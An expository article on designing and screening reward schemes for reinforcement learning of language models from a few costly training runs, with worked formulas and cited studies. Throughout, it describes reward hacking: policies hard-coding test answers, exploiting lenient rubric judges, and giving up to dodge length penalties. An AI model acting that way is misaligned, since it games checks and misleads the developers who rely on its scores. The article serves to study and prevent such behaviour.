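# Choosing a reward scheme for a learned policy from a few training runs

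## The decision, and why so few runs inform it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Robotics researchers use it to teach simulated robots to walk or open drawers. Developers of language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, to improve its mathematics, programming or ability to follow instructions. In each case, someone has to decide what earns a high score. Developers learn how a scoring rule affects a system mainly by training the system with it. Because training is expensive, they usually choose a rule based on only a few training runs.

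### From a reward to a policy

A coding assistant is a language model that writes a program from a description. Researchers call the trained system a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the vocabulary of reinforcement learning to such a model. The situation is the request plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends, when the model receives a single number.

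The grader is whatever computes that number. For the coding assistant, it can be a test suite, which is a set of small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. A grader can also be a person, a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgements. The reward scheme consists of the grader and the weights, caps and penalties that the developer adds to it.

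Training then repeats one step many times. Most runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) drew 48 problems per step and had the model write 16 answers to each. The algorithm compares each answer with the others written for the same problem. Suppose the answers are programs, 4 of the 16 pass their tests, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing program is 0.75 above average and each failing program is 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens of the passing programs more probable and those of the failing programs less probable, by an amount that depends on these gaps. The slightly altered model then writes the next batch. If all 16 programs fail, every gap is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

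Much of this is random, including the order of the problems and the model's choice among several likely tokens. The seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices, and a training run is one complete training under one reward scheme with one seed. The seed does not fully determine the result. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) used one seed for shuffling prompts and sampling answers, but warns that a new run on another system may not produce identical weights, the numbers that make up the model.

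Many reward schemes also charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. With a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), the score that training tries to raise for an answer y to a request x becomes

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the grader's reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the charge. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become four times as likely to write some answer, that answer costs it about 0.14 (illustrative). A high β limits the harm a faulty grader can do, and it limits learning too. Not everyone pays this price: Khatri and colleagues left the term out, in line, they write, with other reports on large-scale training.

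### The reward design problem

The developer of the coding assistant wants programs that work for the people who use them, but passing tests only approximates that. Suppose the request is for a function that sorts lists, and the tests try three lists. The policy can write a program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers. The program earns full reward but cannot sort any other list. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended outcome. Policies can also hack learned graders. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes reward hacking against a reward model for helpfulness, which could worsen performance on complex reasoning.

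Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the developer's problem its general form. They separated the reward from which an agent learns from the "fitness" by which its designer judges it, and defined the best reward as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods in which language models write rewards for simulated robots, states the problem in a compact notation, here slightly simplified:

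R* ∈ arg max E[ F( A(R) ) ], with R drawn from the set of candidates

R is one candidate reward scheme. A is the whole training procedure: the starting model, the practice problems, the learning algorithm and the number of steps. It takes a reward scheme in and gives a trained policy back, so A(R) is the policy that results from training under R. F measures how far that policy achieves the intended outcome; for the coding assistant it might be the share of unseen tasks on which the code works. E is the average over everything random, the seed included. "Arg max" picks out the candidates for which this average is largest, and R* is one of them. (The 2009 version averages over a range of environments, and it scores the agent's whole life, including the blunders it makes while learning. A developer who is about to release a model cares mostly about the finished policy.)

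The formula does not require R to resemble F, and an experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. A simulated agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best reward that gave credit only for being fed did very badly. The best reward overall gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive amounts for being fed. A hungry agent therefore received an extra penalty of 0.04 for thirst, which does not count towards fitness. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties beat the rewards that did not depend on thirst, and some penalties outside that range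 kept agents free of thirst far more of the time but with lower fitness.

Rewarding something other than the true goal can help because the learner is limited. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, builds on this idea and treats the choice of reward as a way to improve a limited agent's performance. The coding assistant has the same trouble whenever all 16 of its programs fail. Partial credit for each test passed would create differences in reward that training could use, but it would also reward programs that do not work.

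Whether that trade is worth making depends on A, and nobody can write A down as a usable formula, because the policy at each step produces the answers from which the next step learns. A small change in the reward alters what the policy writes, which alters what the grader scores, and so on through thousands of steps. *A Bird's-Eye View* gives an example in which a language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the checks that came before training, but the trained policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

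### What a run costs

An exhaustive search over 3,240 rewards is feasible when the agent acts in a six-by-six grid, but training a language model takes far more computing. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that a single run for a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes roughly 240 to 288 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), or about three days on four processors. Changing one ingredient and training again takes about the same amount. Even at 240 GPU-hours per run, testing 3,240 rewards with one seed each would take about 780,000 GPU-hours.

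Compute use rises steeply from there. Khatri and colleagues spent 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours on a first look at each design choice, 16,000 on each fuller comparison and 100,000 on their longest run. For R1-Zero, an earlier model in the same project as R1, *DeepSeek-R1* reports using 512 processors for about 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that the last stages of training for the larger reasoning model in Olmo 3, a family of open language models, took about 97,000 GPU-hours, mostly for reinforcement learning. That would cost about $240,000 at $2.49 per GPU-hour, a cloud provider's April 2026 rental price for the same type of processor, cited in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). A large laboratory can afford many such runs, but it still has to wait for the results. The R1-Zero run took more than eight days,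 and a revision that depends on the result of such a run cannot start until the run ends.

Computing the reward takes up very little of a training run, at least when the grader is a simple program. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in a short first stage of reinforcement learning, the reward calculations took 0.003 hours, about eleven seconds, over 150 training steps. In the later stage, which used much more compute, generating answers took more than 80% of the time. That stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, compared with 327 for the project's other kinds of training combined. The reward scheme can also affect how long a run takes. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), runs on a model of 3 billion parameters took between 20 hours and three days, depending on the dataset and the reward scheme.

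Developers do experiment before the final run. Morrison and colleagues found that 91–93% of the computing for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning went into development, so the trials used at least ten times as much as the final runs. But developers also used those trials to settle how the model generates its answers and how to tune the learning algorithm, and Morrison and colleagues do not separately report the share that went to reward design.

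Repeats of the same configuration are even rarer. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports no configuration with more than one seed, citing limited computing and money. *Two is better than one* (2026) also uses single runs, each lasting several days. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) notes that error bars are "rarely reported" in studies that train language models on automatically checkable answers. Even Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, trained only three independent copies of their main recipe to measure how much results vary. Repeats are more feasible with simulated robots. *A Bird's-Eye View* trained 40 policies in most of its searches and repeated every search with five or ten seeds.

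### Three kinds of ignorance

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant can do only two training runs. The first rewards only programs that pass every test, and the resulting policy solves 62% of a set of unseen tasks. The second gives partial credit, and its policy solves 58% (illustrative numbers). Three problems make it hard to choose a reward scheme from these figures.

One is chance variation between runs. *LODESTAR* (2026), which describes a system for choosing between candidate answers, reports three runs that differed only in how the seed grouped and ordered the training questions. They scored 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a repeat of the first run with the same seed scored 0.5333. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and measured the share of problems solved. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was about half a percentage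 point or less for a model of 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a smaller one. If the coding assistant behaves like that, a gap of four points is probably real. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a range of 7.7 points over three seeds of one fine-tuned model, more than any change of data or recipe in the paper produced. With that much spread, a gap of four points means very little. Robotics researchers met this problem earlier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the seed in simulated control tasks and got learning curves that did not overlap. No general figure for the spread exists, so the developer has to estimate it for the system at hand, which takes more runs.

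Measuring the intended outcome also introduces error. Part of this is sampling error. On a set of 200 tasks, a score of 62% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. More tasks would reduce that error, but they would not fix a check that measures the wrong thing, such as one that ignores whether anybody can maintain the code. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the authors watched videos of trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for a suite of robot-arm tasks (0.78) but only weakly for a suite of humanoid tasks (0.26). The study had only two raters, but the difference is large. When a score is so weakly related to the intended outcome, extra seeds only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

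*Two is better than one* gives confidence intervals over test questions and openly states that it gives none over training seeds. Its intervals estimate how well this one policy would do on further questions. They are easy to mistake for a measure of how much results would vary if somebody trained again under the same reward scheme, which they don't cover.

The developer also has no data on rewards that nobody has tried. The developer might now think of a third scheme, which gives partial credit but subtracts a penalty for programs that contain the test inputs word for word. Running more seeds of the two old schemes, or using a better set of tasks, would provide no direct evidence about it. The developer can score all the existing programs under the new scheme within seconds, but those programs come from policies trained on other rewards, and a policy trained under the new scheme would write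 different ones. Any forecast therefore depends on an assumption about how behaviour changes with the reward, and the eight button-pressing rewards give reason not to assume that similar-looking rewards lead to similar policies. Changing the model size creates a related problem. DeepSeek's researchers experimented on a model of 30 billion parameters before they trained one of 660 billion, and they had to trust that the larger model would respond in much the same way.

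The developer starts by writing candidate rewards, screens out the poor ones without training, and divides the available runs among the rest. The developer then judges the noisy results, checks them for reward hacking, and revises the reward. The last steps are to predict how the policy would respond to rewards that no run has tried, choose one despite the remaining uncertainty, and correct it after release.

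## Writing the candidate reward schemes

Developers build reward schemes from programmed checks of the result, learned reward models, written rubrics, rewards for intermediate steps, and penalties for length or cost. Each of these leaves something out, and the policy often learns to exploit the gap during training. Learning the usual gaps takes little effort compared with a training run, so developers should do it before writing any candidates.

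### Programmed checks

A programmed check compares the output with something the developer can state exactly. Yang and colleagues list the common forms for language models: comparing a final answer with the known one, running a test suite, checking the text against a required format, and comparing a program's structure with that of a reference solution. Such checks are precise, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that they are useful only where a ground truth exists. For example, a test suite can establish that a function sorts a given list, but not that its code is readable.

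A policy typically exploits a reward scheme by getting the checked cases right by the wrong means, as with the stored answers described earlier. People do this too. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test because the results counted towards her own rating. Hiding the test cases and changing them often makes answers harder to store, but it doesn't help with qualities that no test covers.

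### Learned reward models

Often no program can recognise a good output, but people can say which of two outputs they prefer. A reward model turns those choices into scores, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, which McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, apply to simulated robots. For two outputs A and B it reads

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [ exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) ]

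where r_A and r_B are the scores. If program A scores 2 and program B scores 1, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73% (illustrative). Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the judges' recorded choices become as probable as possible. If three judges in four prefer A, the gap that fits best is log 3, about 1.1.

Only the gap between scores affects the predictions, so adding 100 to every score would change none of them. A program that scores 2 probably beats one that scores 1, but it may still be bad. The judges' choices constrain the scores only for outputs that resemble the ones they compared. For other outputs, the score depends on how the network extrapolates. Some of these scores are too high and some too low, and training moves the policy towards outputs whose scores are too high.

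McKinney and colleagues showed this in a small simulated world of two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. They fitted a reward model to comparisons of an agent's behaviour while the agent was still learning. Since the agent mostly stayed inside, the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and the reward model wrongly gave some places there high rewards. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch. Some did better than the original agent, but almost as many earned close to nothing under the true reward. Averaging five reward models prevented this. In a second task, with a simulated running robot, an agent that trained longer between comparisons performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model performed worse.

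The tasks were simple and a program supplied the preferences, so these experiments give no estimate of how large the effect is for language models. But a developer who reuses one run's reward model in the next is doing the same thing, and a good first policy is weak evidence that its reward model can train a second policy.

With language models, the typical exploit is more mundane. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) says that preference-based reward models tend to pick up on response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. A policy can then raise its score by writing longer, neater answers that are no better.

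### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric divides quality into criteria that a language model can judge separately. Gunjal and colleagues generated a list of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. In one version of their method, the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where gₖ is 1 if the judge finds criterion k satisfied and 0 if not, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. An answer that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses an optional one earns 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85.

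The version that worked best shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for a single rating. Its relative improvement over a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A single generic rubric for all questions did worse. The medical result probably overstates the method's benefit, because HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics. The smaller gain on the science test does not have this problem, but each science score is an average over ten evaluations of one trained model, not over ten training runs.

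The judge in those experiments was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) examined what happens when such a judge supplies the reward for a long time. Its four main runs covered medicine and science, each with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and a more expensive model as the strong judge. Within each subject, only the judge differed. Three still stronger models graded the answers afterwards. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and measured the share that all three models rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

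The most common error, about a third of the cases, was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. Policies typically exploit rubrics in this way, and a simple precaution is to put only one requirement in each criterion. Two papers propose more elaborate remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every step, so the rubric varies during training. To study the problem in a controlled setting, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known biases into the judge so they could identify when a policy began to exploit those biases.

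Programmed checks and rubrics can also be combined. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a project that used programmed checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. That result doesn't show what happens when two graders score the same answer, as the developer of the coding assistant would want. One option is to count the second grader's score, whether from a rubric or a reward model, only when the program passes its tests. Pleasant style then can't make up for broken code, although a policy that passes the tests can still exploit the second grader.

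### Rewards for intermediate steps

Rewards for partial progress give training a signal when every attempt fails. For language models, a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues report that Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps, and that later projects labelled them automatically, in some cases by estimating how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step. One comparison found that labels based on such estimates were often worse than human labels.

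A reward for progress does not measure whether the agent eventually reaches the goal, and the typical exploit is to earn reward for the same progress again and again. Randløv and Alstrøm reported an early case in 1998. They rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every situation s. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

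F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

A row of four positions leading to a goal shows the difference. Each move forward or back loses 1 point, except the last move, into the goal, which earns 100. Going straight to the goal from the first position earns 97. If each of the first three forward moves also earns an ordinary bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so a round trip earns 1. With no discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects an unlimited total, and heading for the goal is no longer the best policy. If the bonus instead comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, a step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts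 3. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did with no bonus. The potentials add the same 9 points to every route from the first position to the goal, so the ranking of routes does not change.

The general proof is similar. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. *Reward Shaping* also shows that, under an assumption about the dynamics of the environment, no other kind of added bonus always preserves the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward, not only added bonuses, that preserve the optimal policies.

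According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee and can change the best policy. The guarantee also applies to optimal and near-optimal policies, and a language model may be far from optimal when training stops.

In the kind of training described in the first section, the bonus usually has no effect on the update. Language models are usually trained without discounting, so the bonuses over a whole answer add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The guarantee requires all finished answers to have the same potential, so all 16 answers to a request gain the same amount and their distances from the average stay the same. The bonus can help only an algorithm that gives credit to individual steps.

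Partial credit for tests passed is not potential-based, so it does change those distances and can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy writes programs that pass all ten tests 30% of the time and none otherwise, while another writes programs that always pass exactly six. All-or-nothing scoring gives the first policy the higher average score, 0.3 to 0, but partial credit favours the second, 0.6 to 0.3. The developer should therefore treat partial credit as a different objective, not as a harmless aid to learning.

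### Penalties for length and cost

A length penalty reflects the time or money that every user spends on longer outputs, but not whether the extra length was useful. A policy typically exploits it by giving up. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct program earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0005. On a hard problem, 1,000 tokens of work give a 10% chance of success, for an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. A ten-token refusal earns −0.005, so training favours the refusal.

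The developer can avoid this by penalizing length only when the program passes and keeping the penalty below 1. The attempt then has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the refusal has a reward of 0. A penalty on computing time or calls to outside tools creates the same incentive, and the same change removes it.

### Qualities that nobody rewards

A measure can be perfectly accurate and still cause trouble if it covers only part of the job. Critics of paying teachers by test scores worry that teachers will drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom turned this worry into a model. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. If that measurement is exact, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

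α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which effort on the second task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If the tasks do not interact, C₁₂ is zero and the employer should pay the full value, B₁. As an illustration, if B₁ = B₂ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, the tasks compete and the best rate falls to 0.5. If B₂, the value of the unmeasured task, is 3, the best rate is −0.5. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more than B₁.

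In the extreme case, the unmeasured task is indispensable and both tasks draw on the same pool of attention. The best contract is then a fixed wage, because any commission would pull all the attention to the measured task. This conclusion assumes that people do some work without being paid extra for it, which the paper defends at some length.

The analogy is loose because a language model has no wages or private costs. Still, an answer has limited room, and training for one quality changes weights that also affect the others. The starting model's habits resemble the effort a worker gives for a fixed wage. For example, it may write readable code even though nothing in the scheme rewards readability. Mahmoud and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. Even with the strong judge, graders who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while graders without a rubric preferred the starting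 model. After training, answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers offer the link to the rubrics' structure as a hypothesis.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask theory to AI directly and claim that reward hacking is inevitable. Their main result rests on four assumptions: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than exist, the policy responds to the evaluation, and it has limited effort to distribute. They also assume that the policy behaves as if it gave each quality i the weight

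λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not.

Here wᵢ is the developer's true weight, rᵢ is the reward's weight, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of behaviour that the reward drives. Qualities the reward doesn't cover have rᵢ = 0, so they lose the λ share of their weight. Because total effort is fixed, effort shifts away from them and the outcome is worse than it could be.

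Limited effort is essential to the result, because without it the qualities would not compete and rewarding one would not draw effort away from another. Incomplete coverage is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't necessary because an evaluation that covers every quality with the wrong weights also distorts effort. It isn't sufficient because a single score equal to the developer's true objective, Σ wᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the level of quality i, has only one dimension, yet a policy that maximises it does exactly what the developer wants. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but one direction is enough if it is the right one. Their proof works because the model gives uncovered qualities no weight at all in the reward, which is a stronger assumption than finite evaluation. Since nobody has a score equal to the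 true objective, the distortion comes from errors in the score, which counting its dimensions does not reveal.

A second result concerns policies that use tools. The number of qualities to check grows with the number of pairs of tools, while Wang and Huang expect spending on evaluation to grow more slowly, so coverage shrinks towards zero. They conclude that hacking gets steadily worse. This assumes that distortion always rises as coverage falls, which their first result does not establish. If the evaluation covers nothing, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the model's policy behaves ideally. In an illustrative case with 100 equally valuable qualities, each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward's weight on covered qualities equals the true one. With λ = 0.5, covering 50 qualities loses 5% of the achievable value, and covering only one loses 0.5%.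 With λ = 0.99, the losses are 29% and 80%. The danger of low coverage therefore depends on λ, which is how strongly the reward drives behaviour, and the paper contains no experiment that measures this.

Wang and Huang also offer an index for predicting distortion: the policy's weight on a quality divided by the true weight. They read a value above 1 as a sign of excessive effort, which is wrong when another quality has a much higher index, because total effort is fixed. Comparing qualities is still useful, and a developer can do it roughly on paper by listing the qualities that matter, noting which ones each candidate rewards, and asking which of the others compete with those for effort.

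### A small set of candidates

Each additional scheme takes a run that could have repeated another, so the set should be small. For the coding assistant, three might be enough. The baseline is all-or-nothing scoring, and the second scheme gives partial credit. The third gives 0.8 for passing everything and adds up to 0.2 from a readability rubric only if everything passes. The second and third each differ from the baseline in one respect, and the practice problems, number of steps and KL penalty stay the same. All three keep the reward between 0 and 1, because doubling every reward while leaving β unchanged has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, which would be a second change. The comparison should also include the starting model, since it needs no training run and the graders without a rubric preferred it in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

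Gunjal and colleagues trained one model in several ways and scored each version on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Their results show what can go wrong without a suitable baseline.

| Grader | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Adding both a reference answer and a rubric gains 12 points, but their effects partly overlap. The reference answer alone adds 7.8 points. The rubric adds 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. A developer who compared only the first and last figures would miss this overlap and credit the rubric with all 12 points. The gap between 31.7% and 32.0% is far too small to rank those two schemes, given how much results can vary between seeds.

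A set in which each scheme changes only one thing will miss any two changes that help only in combination. If the developer has a specific reason to expect such an effect, the set should include a scheme that makes both changes. There are then four schemes instead of three, with fewer runs for each.

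## Screening candidates before training a policy

Before training anything, the developer of the coding assistant can test the three schemes on existing programs, because grading requires only an output. The developer can score programs of known quality to check whether each scheme ranks good work above bad, and score samples from the starting model to see which behaviour each scheme would make more common.

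### Ranking stored outputs

The developer collects programs from earlier projects and other models, and adds some deliberately bad ones, such as the sorting program with stored answers. If a scheme scores that program as highly as a real sorting function, the developer has found a fault in minutes. With mostly good outputs, the developer would learn little about how a reward treats bad ones. The reward models of McKinney and colleagues went wrong for this reason.

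The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) turns such comparisons into one number. A trajectory is a complete record of behaviour, such as one flight of a simulated spacecraft or one finished program. A person chooses the better trajectory in each of many pairs, and the reward "chooses" the one with the higher total. Then

TAC = (P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀) ]

where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X₀ the number that only the reward ties, and Y₀ the number that only the person ties. The result runs from −1 to 1.

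Suppose a programmer has ranked 40 pairs of programs without ties (illustrative numbers). All-or-nothing scoring agrees with the programmer on 18 pairs, reverses 2 and ties the other 20, usually because both programs fail. Its TAC is (18 − 2) / √(40 × 20), or 0.57. Partial credit agrees on 30 pairs and reverses 10, for a TAC of 0.50. The two coefficients are close, but all-or-nothing scoring gives no guidance on half the pairs, while partial credit gives wrong guidance on a quarter of them, so the developer should read the reversed pairs as well as the coefficient.

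*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the TAC helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better clip in each of 148 pairs, and each participant saw 15 of these pairs. Five participants saw the total reward their weights gave each clip, and the other six saw both the totals and the TAC. The researchers then trained policies on each participant's final weights, using five seeds per participant. Policies from the TAC group landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the other group. The TAC group also reported a 30% lower workload.

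The groups were tiny, with standard errors of 18 and 20 points, and the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test. One group of five people had a mean of 20% with a standard error of 20 points, which happens when one person's reward works almost every time and the other four almost never do. One more successful reward in that group would have changed the comparison a great deal. Both groups also had the stored comparisons, so the study measured the benefit of summarising them, not of having them. The clips came from agents the researchers had trained on various rewards, which takes little compute in Lunar Lander but a lot for a language model.

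Agreement with stored pairs also leaves much of the reward undetermined. Muslimani and colleagues fitted Lunar Lander weights directly to all 148 choices, using a smooth version of the TAC. The resulting policies landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for policies trained with the simulator's standard reward. In a racing game, they used two methods to fit the weight on progress along the track to 1,429 comparisons. The methods gave weights of 0.5 and 7.0, and the resulting policies' average lap times were 277.7 and 270.7 seconds, respectively.

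### The distance between two rewards

When the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, a researcher can compare a candidate with it directly. Subtracting one from the other would mislead, because rewards with very different numbers can have the same best policy, as the potential-based bonuses in the previous section showed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore remove such bonuses first. Their EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) replaces the reward for a move from s to s′ by action a with

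C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where γ is the discount factor and the capital letters are situations and actions drawn at random. A bonus based on a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from the first term and adds it back through −R(s, A, S′), so it cancels. The other terms do the same for s′ and for constants. The second step takes a collection of moves and computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards. The distance is √[(1 − ρ)/2], which is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for none and 1 for exact opposites.

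In one test, a simulated point had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one produced policies that scored −5.5 and −5.6, while two at 0.57 and 0.78 produced policies that scored −27 and −31. The researchers also designed a misleading reward, identical to the true one except for a false goal in a remote spot behind the wall. Its distance was 0.017 when measured on the moves of a randomly acting agent, which seldom reached that spot. This was smaller than the distance for any of the four learned rewards, but the policy trained on the misleading reward scored −30. Adding an expert's moves to the random ones raised the distance to 0.40, because the combined moves went round the wall more often.

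Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. A policy that is optimal for the wrong reward loses at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

of true reward, where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ the typical size of the true reward, and K a measure of coverage. If an optimal policy makes some move 20 times as often as the collection contains it, K is at least 20. The limit is often too loose to use. Take rewards of 1 or −1 per step, γ = 0.99, K = 20 and a distance of only 0.01 (illustrative). The formula allows a loss of 320, but the largest loss possible is 200. *STARC* (2023) adds that EPIC gives no limit on the loss as a share of the reward that was available, and that two rewards can be some distance apart even though they rank all policies identically.

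In practice, EPIC is more useful for comparing candidates with each other than with the true reward, because a developer who had the true reward would not need a substitute. If two schemes have the same scale and almost zero distance over a varied collection of transitions, training a policy on each would probably waste a run.

### Predicting the policy from the starting model

Scale matters because of the KL penalty, which also makes a direct forecast possible. For a single request, training tries to maximise the average of the penalised score from the first section, R(y) − β log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]. At the maximum, this net score must be the same for every answer. If one answer had a higher net score than another, moving a little probability towards it would raise the average. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

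π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy is the starting model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, note that no other policy does as well.

Suppose the starting model produces some exploit in 0.1% of its answers, and the grader gives the exploit 1.5 and every honest answer 1.0 (illustrative). With β at 0.1, the exploit gains a factor of exp(0.5/0.1), or 148, over honest answers. Its predicted share is

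0.001 × 148 / (0.001 × 148 + 0.999) = 13%

With β at 0.05, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the exploit's share is 96%. Yet the chance that 500 samples from the starting model contain the exploit at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. The developer would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The formula also shows that the trained policy depends on the size of the reward differences, which a ranking omits. In an example by Wang and colleagues with β = 1, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time before training. If the reward is 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one, the trained policy is neutral 23% of the time. If the rewards are 0 and 3, it is neutral 69% of the time. Both reward schemes rank the neutral answer first, so both have a TAC of 1. They differ only by a scale factor and an added constant,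 both of which EPIC ignores.

For the coding assistant, all three candidates cap the reward at 1, so an exploit cannot get a higher reward than a perfect program. This keeps exploits from overtaking honest programs on easy requests. For illustration, if 30% of the starting model's programs pass honestly and 0.1% pass by cheating, training multiplies both shares by the same factor, and honest programs still outnumber exploits by 300 to 1. On a hard request, honest passes might make up only 0.01%, with exploits still at 0.1%. After training with β at 0.05, nearly every program then passes its tests, but 91% of them are exploits. The developer should therefore look for exploits mainly among requests that the starting model almost never solves.

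### Best-of-n sampling and guided decoding

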